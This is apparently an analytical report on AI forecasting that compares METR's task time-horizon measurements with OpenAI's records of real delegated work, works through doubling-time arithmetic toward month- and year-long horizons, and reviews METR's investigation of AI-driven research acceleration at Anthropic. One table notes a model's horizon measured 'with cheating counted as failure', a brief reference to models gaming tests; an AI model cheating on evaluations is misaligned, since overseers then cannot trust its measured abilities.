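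The direction of this gap is hard to dispute, but its size depends on test horizons that nobody has measured. Naam estimates them for models stronger than those METR has tested, using the rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying his ratios by his real-work horizons gives implied test horizons of roughly 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured is 3 to 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

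Different choices give very different ratios for OpenAI:

| Success rate | Test horizon | Real-work horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.8 hours, implied by Naam's extrapolation | 16 minutes | 33 |
| 80% | 3 to 4 hours, measured for Claude Mythos Preview | 16 minutes | 11 to 15 |
| 50% | At least 16 hours, measured for Claude Mythos Preview | 2.2 hours | At least 7 |
| 50% | 11.3 hours, measured for GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating counted as failure | 2.2 hours | 5 |

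The lower ratios rely on the horizon measured for Mythos Preview, which is probably too short for this comparison because the model dates from the spring and OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger agents by October. However, a similar extrapolation from Anthropic's version of the index predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, 1.4 to 1.8 times what METR then measured. If Naam's figure is too high by the same proportion, the ratio falls from 33 to between 18 and 24.

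The gap is also smaller at 50% than at 80%, though how much smaller is unclear because METR's suite can't measure 50% horizons above 16 hours. Naam shows a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, with an estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, the ratio at 50% is between 14 and 18.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated test horizon. The two-point estimates support this at 80%. If test horizons doubled every four months, they grew 3.4-fold between March and October, while real-work horizons grew 1.3-fold, so the gap widened 2.6-fold. At 50%, real-work horizons grew 2.6-fold and the gap widened by only about 30%, which is well within the error of these rough estimates. The widening gap therefore mainly concerns reliability.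 It matters to people who need work to be right most of the time, but it is much weaker evidence that progress on real tasks has stalled.

### How the choice of tasks biases the records

METR gives every model the same tasks, at least until it changes the suite. In a company, the tasks change whenever people change their minds about what is worth delegating. Several effects follow, and they don't all point the same way:

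| What happens | Effect on the recorded horizon | Effect on recorded growth |
|---|---|---|
| Staff delegate harder tasks as agents improve | Too short | Too slow |
| Staff learn which tasks agents do well and keep the rest | Too long for research as a whole | Too fast |
| Vague or impossible requests count as failures | Too short | Little, unless their share changes |
| Task lengths reflect the speed of experts in their own code | Too short beside METR's | Little, unless the ratio changes |
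| Tasks with uncertain outcomes drop out | Probably too long, because clear outcomes favour checkable work | Unclear |

The recorded completion rate can understate agents' improvement when researchers start delegating harder tasks of the same length. Suppose that in spring researchers delegate only routine three-hour tasks, and agents complete 40% of them. By autumn, agents complete 70% of the routine tasks and 20% of harder three-hour tasks that nobody would have delegated in spring. If half of the delegated tasks are the harder kind, the recorded rate is 45%. It has risen by only five percentage points, although the rate on routine tasks has risen by 30.

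OpenAI's September post gives some support to this reply to Naam, because it found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Researchers also had many more chances to try tasks that were unlikely to succeed. By October, each averaged 5.7 agent-workdays a day, and more than two thirds had daily peaks of at least four simultaneous agents. When a failed attempt takes only a few minutes of attention, people will reasonably delegate tasks they expect to fail.

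The growth in monitoring and technical help points in the opposite direction, because agents do well at both. A company could separate the two effects by saving the tasks its staff delegated in March, with the code and files as they were then, and giving them to October's agents. The mix of tasks would then be the same in both months. This would be harder for work that depended on a training run in progress or a conversation with a colleague, but should be feasible for much of the coding.

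METR tries to write clear instructions for the people who take its tests, and it removes or repairs tasks that turn out to be broken. A researcher at a laboratory, by contrast, may vaguely ask an agent to "make the loader faster" without saying which data matter, or may ask for something that can't be done.

If 10% of the requests behind OpenAI's October rates were impossible for anyone, agents completed 51% of the feasible tasks in the shorter band and 39% in the longer one. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 3.0, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% of requests at every length were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, and an agent that failed any feasible tasks would have no 80% horizon. This is another reason to trust ratios at 50% more than those at 80%.

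Naam already allows for such requests in his 16-minute figure, and he finds that the uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions much. It may also be better to keep the vague requests, although removing impossible ones gives a fairer measure of ability. A good colleague asks what "faster" means, or guesses correctly from having worked on the project before, so removing vague requests hides a real difference between agents and experienced staff.

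**Expert speed.** Naam accepts that an expert may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR times, which is consistent with METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates represent the time its own researchers would need, a task recorded as 16 minutes might take one of the people METR times over two and a half hours. Dividing by ten reduces Naam's ratio of 33 to a gap of about threefold and leaves no gap for the 50% ratios in the table.

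This may be the largest correction, but it depends on whose time OpenAI estimated. The September post describes it only as the time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates are for a competent programmer who has never seen OpenAI's code, the lengths already follow METR's convention and no correction applies. Timing both the usual researcher and a skilled outsider on even a few dozen delegated tasks would show how much of Naam's gap comes from comparing experts with newcomers.

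## Forecasts of general capability from task length

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster needs four numbers: the current horizon, its doubling time, a threshold, and an allowance for the gap between tests and real work. The threshold is the horizon that the forecaster thinks would be enough for general capability, or for automating AI research. If growth stays exponential, the wait is

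*doubling time × log₂(threshold × gap / test horizon)*

where the gap is how many times longer the test horizon is than the real-work horizon.

Because of the logarithm, mistakes about the threshold or the gap have a limited effect on the forecast date. If the horizon doubles every four months, a threshold twice as long delays the date by four months, and one ten times as long delays it by 13. A mistake about the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion.

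The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes this phrase to criticise using the measure for such extrapolation. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR made a looser forecast of the same kind, writing that agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold.

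### How long a horizon is long enough

Kwa and colleagues used a threshold of one work-month, or 167 hours, for two reasons. A new employee often takes about a month to learn enough about a company to be useful, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn this context as people do. Ngo's list of tasks for a one-month AGI also includes some with obvious economic value, such as founding a startup.

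Neither reason fully applies to a horizon measured on tests. METR designed its tasks to need little local knowledge, so a system could reach 167 hours on them without learning how a particular company works. Ngo's standard for a one-month AGI is also much stricter than a 50% horizon.

Forecasters don't always mean the same number of hours by a month-long task. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, starts from Claude Opus 4.6's task length of 12 hours and a seven-month doubling time, and expects AI to manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. Those dates fit a month of about 730 hours, counted around the clock. In working hours, which METR uses, the same trend reaches those milestones in early 2027, spring 2028 and mid-2030, each more than a year earlier.

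The AI Futures Project sets a higher threshold for what it calls an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the project defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need. The model required a horizon of three years, which the project later cut to one year. This removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent pace.

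A threshold of a year or more allows for the gap between tests and real work. Naam credits the project's forecasters with expecting such a gap. A forecaster who chooses a long threshold for this reason and also multiplies it by the gap would be counting the gap twice.

Some milestones include requirements that a horizon can't measure. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* has to do a company's coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This work includes implementing experiments but not choosing them. A system could have a horizon of many years and still be too slow or too expensive to qualify.

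AI researchers sometimes use a much shorter threshold. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. Four named growing task horizons as a key measure of progress towards automated AI research. They described a path from the systems of the time, which could do one- to two-hour software tasks, to systems that handle research projects of 40 hours or more on their own. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace.

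We can't tell from these interviews how common that view is, because most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. Of the 25 who did, 17 expected AI to become more autonomous gradually, starting with programming, and one thought that a model really good at coding would already be almost very good at machine learning research. A forecast based on software horizons relies on the assumption that skill at coding carries over to research in this way. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested are evidence against it, since they handled the engineering well but made poor decisions about the research.

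Ngo's scale of task lengths has a threshold at one year, where it ends, but Cotra's 2020 model has no such endpoint because its "horizon" concerns feedback in training. Her forecast depended on when developers could afford enough training computation.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" is important because extrapolating current trends makes no allowance for obstacles that haven't appeared yet.

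### From 16 hours, or 16 minutes, to a month

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. Starting from the 80% real-work horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, it takes 9.3. The table also includes the two other combinations of test or real work with 50% or 80% success:

| Starting horizon | Success rate | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
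|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, METR's tests | 50% | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 4 hours, METR's tests | 80% | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| 2.2 hours, OpenAI's records | 50% | 6.2 | 18 months | 25 months | 44 months |
| 16 minutes, OpenAI's records | 80% | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 65 months |

The test horizons date from spring 2026 and the real-work horizons from October, so these waits end anywhere between early 2027 and early 2032.

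The 16-hour figure is for tests at 50% success, while the 16-minute figure is for real work at 80%, so the two differ in both task type and success rate. If task length doubles every four months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 8 months to the wait on tests and 12 months in OpenAI's records of real work. Moving from tests to real work adds 11 months at 50% success and about 15 months at 80%.

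The real-work rows also depend on real-work horizons growing as fast as test horizons. In OpenAI's records, the rough 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October. At that rate, a one-month horizon would be about 31 months away. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16 over the same period. If it kept growing at that rate, it would take 18 years to reach one month.

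The 18-year figure is too unreliable to plan around, since it depends on an 80% horizon that can more than halve when one success rate changes by three percentage points. But it shows why the growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. Naam accepts that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. His forecast is slower mainly because he thinks the gap is widening.

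An AI system with a month-long time horizon on software tasks would still not have general capability. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* accepts that AI systems in 2030 may do software tasks that take engineers a month, but expects them to struggle in other areas, where they may also improve more slowly. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) consider whether companies will stop buying software and have agents build it instead. They find that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, but call their projections "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching". Customers may not want to maintain a product even if agents become capable of building it.

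### Whether growth speeds up or slows down

The AI Futures Project expects task length to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One reason is that better AI speeds up AI research. The other is that longer tasks may require fewer and fewer new skills. A system might have to learn to keep good notes to get from one-day tasks to one-week tasks, but one that can run a six-month project may need almost no new skills to run a one-year project.

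Ord and Naam expect slower growth. A small change in the pace of each doubling shows how much this dispute matters. In the table, the first doubling takes about four months, and each later one takes 10% less time, the same time, or 10% more:

| Each doubling takes | 16 hours to one month | 16 hours to one year | 16 minutes to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 21 months | 25 months |
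| The same time | 14 months | 28 months | 37 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 15 months | 38 months | 57 months |

The shape of the curve has little effect on a forecast that starts from 16-hour tasks and requires only month-long ones, but a large effect if the forecast starts from 16-minute tasks or requires year-long ones.

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The choice of threshold then makes little difference, because a three-year horizon would arrive only about three months after a one-year horizon. The forecast depends mostly on the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, and METR's data are far too noisy to estimate it.

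The available evidence doesn't establish an accelerating curve. On three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, the best fit was two straight trends, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. If the switch to reasoning caused the change, growth since then may be exponential at a higher but constant rate. Epoch AI adds that several accelerating curves also fit individual measures well.

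Marcus objects that METR's chart doesn't show how the improvements came about. He thinks much of the progress in early 2026 came from tools around the models, such as code interpreters and checks on results, and less from making the models bigger. If he is right, extending the trend assumes that engineers will keep finding tools of similar value. This is a reasonable worry about any extrapolation, though the long-run trend has lasted through several changes in how developers improve their models.

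Spending on training and running models can't keep growing at recent rates indefinitely. If a company's largest training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year, a single run would cost $243 billion after five years. Ord has also argued that much of the recent improvement came from using more computation each time a model runs, which makes every task more expensive. If progress depends on growing budgets, it should slow when companies can no longer increase them as quickly.

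This argument is strong over ten years but much weaker over one or two, because companies may be able to keep increasing their spending for another year or two. Better algorithms could also make up for slower growth in spending, especially if AI helps find them.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway increase in capability. He thinks much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or from rare creative ideas, which they had not yet shown they could produce. He also thinks researchers who use AI may learn less than their productivity suggests, because someone who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it.

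Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. This is a much higher standard than the one for an automated coder, so he and the AI Futures Project disagree partly because they are forecasting different things.

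Ord also expects a delay between intelligence and competence at senior jobs. A brilliant graduate couldn't run Apple straight away, because the job depends on relationships and on experience of the company's culture. He estimates that a superintelligent system might need from six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. A horizon measured on self-contained tasks would not reveal this delay.

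### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Some of the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from an investigation that METR published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

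According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that training computation had not started to grow faster. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic now makes an extra year of progress every year, roughly 0.8 of it due to AI. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, AI adds about a quarter of a year of progress every year.

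Staff gave far higher estimates of their own productivity in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

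METR also had doubts about its main estimate, because the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The newsletter writer thezvi points out that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos.

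Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to withhold most of the key evidence. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

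KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations but depends on AI companies for access. METR still contradicted Anthropic, writing that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". That is some evidence of independence, but it does not replace the missing data.

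If time horizons had been doubling every four months and then sped up in line with METR's estimate, the time needed to go from 16-hour to work-month horizons would fall from 14 months to about 7. It would fall to 10 months at 1.3 times the earlier pace and to under 5 at 3 times. This calculation applies an estimate from one company to the whole field, and Anthropic may have improved quickly partly because it was catching up with its competitors.

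If the pace of progress doubles once and stays there, task horizons still grow exponentially, with a doubling time half as long. Growth stays faster than exponential only if each improvement in AI speeds up research further. METR saw a significant risk of this because it found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that judgement, which had changed several times during the investigation.

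### How earlier forecasts have done

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised its prediction as an intelligence explosion in 2027 that reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario's horizon path and several other forecasts can now be compared with later results:

| Forecast | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 27 minutes at the end of 2025, then 3 to 4 hours in spring 2026 |
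| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Tasks that take people months by late 2026 | No direct measurement, but Naam's extrapolation implies about 9 hours at 80% success |
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 50% horizon of one work-month between late 2028 and early 2031 | Not yet due, but growth has been faster than the seven-month trend |
| METR staff poll, late 2025 | 68% chance of a 50% horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% chance of one above 32 | At least 16 hours by spring 2026, with 32 beyond what METR's suite could measure |

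The task length *AI 2027* predicted for the end of 2025 was nine times too long, but because the curve is exponential, the prediction was only a few months early. Its prediction for late 2026 looks much worse. The scenario had systems doing tasks of several months, and even one work-month is 19 times Naam's implied test horizon.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after about three.

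Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, underestimated progress. A seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour task length in February 2025 gives just over three hours a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by then. A four-month doubling time would have given eight hours, which is still too low.

The METR staff poll did well, although only 10 people answered one question and 12 the other. The best horizon at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the seven-month doubling trend would have raised it to only about 10 hours by the end of 2026. The staff correctly expected faster growth. They also rightly warned of a substantial chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report, because its suite had too few tasks beyond eight hours.

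Other forecasters close to the field underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of Greenblatt's range is barely compatible with METR's range.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have repeatedly changed their dates. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* tracks their median dates for a superhuman coder, which moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland then moved theirs earlier at the start of 2026. In August, the project reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly.

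METR's report led to a much bigger change in November. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. All the project's forecasters now expect such a system in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Thezvi thinks their dates moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

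Simply extrapolating time horizons gives later dates than these. If horizons double every four months, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach the project's one-year threshold in the second half of 2028, and its 80% horizon would reach it in 2029. A date in 2027 therefore requires faster growth, a lower threshold or a different kind of evidence.

The project now relies heavily on the pace of research. It calculates that, if METR's estimates are right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Yet the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success appears to be far behind that scenario. AI may therefore speed up research well before it can do long projects alone, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about using models mainly as assistants. People can divide a project into short tasks, check the results and decide what to do next.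 A system that replaced those people would have to do all of this itself, and faster research with people still in charge is only weak evidence that it could.
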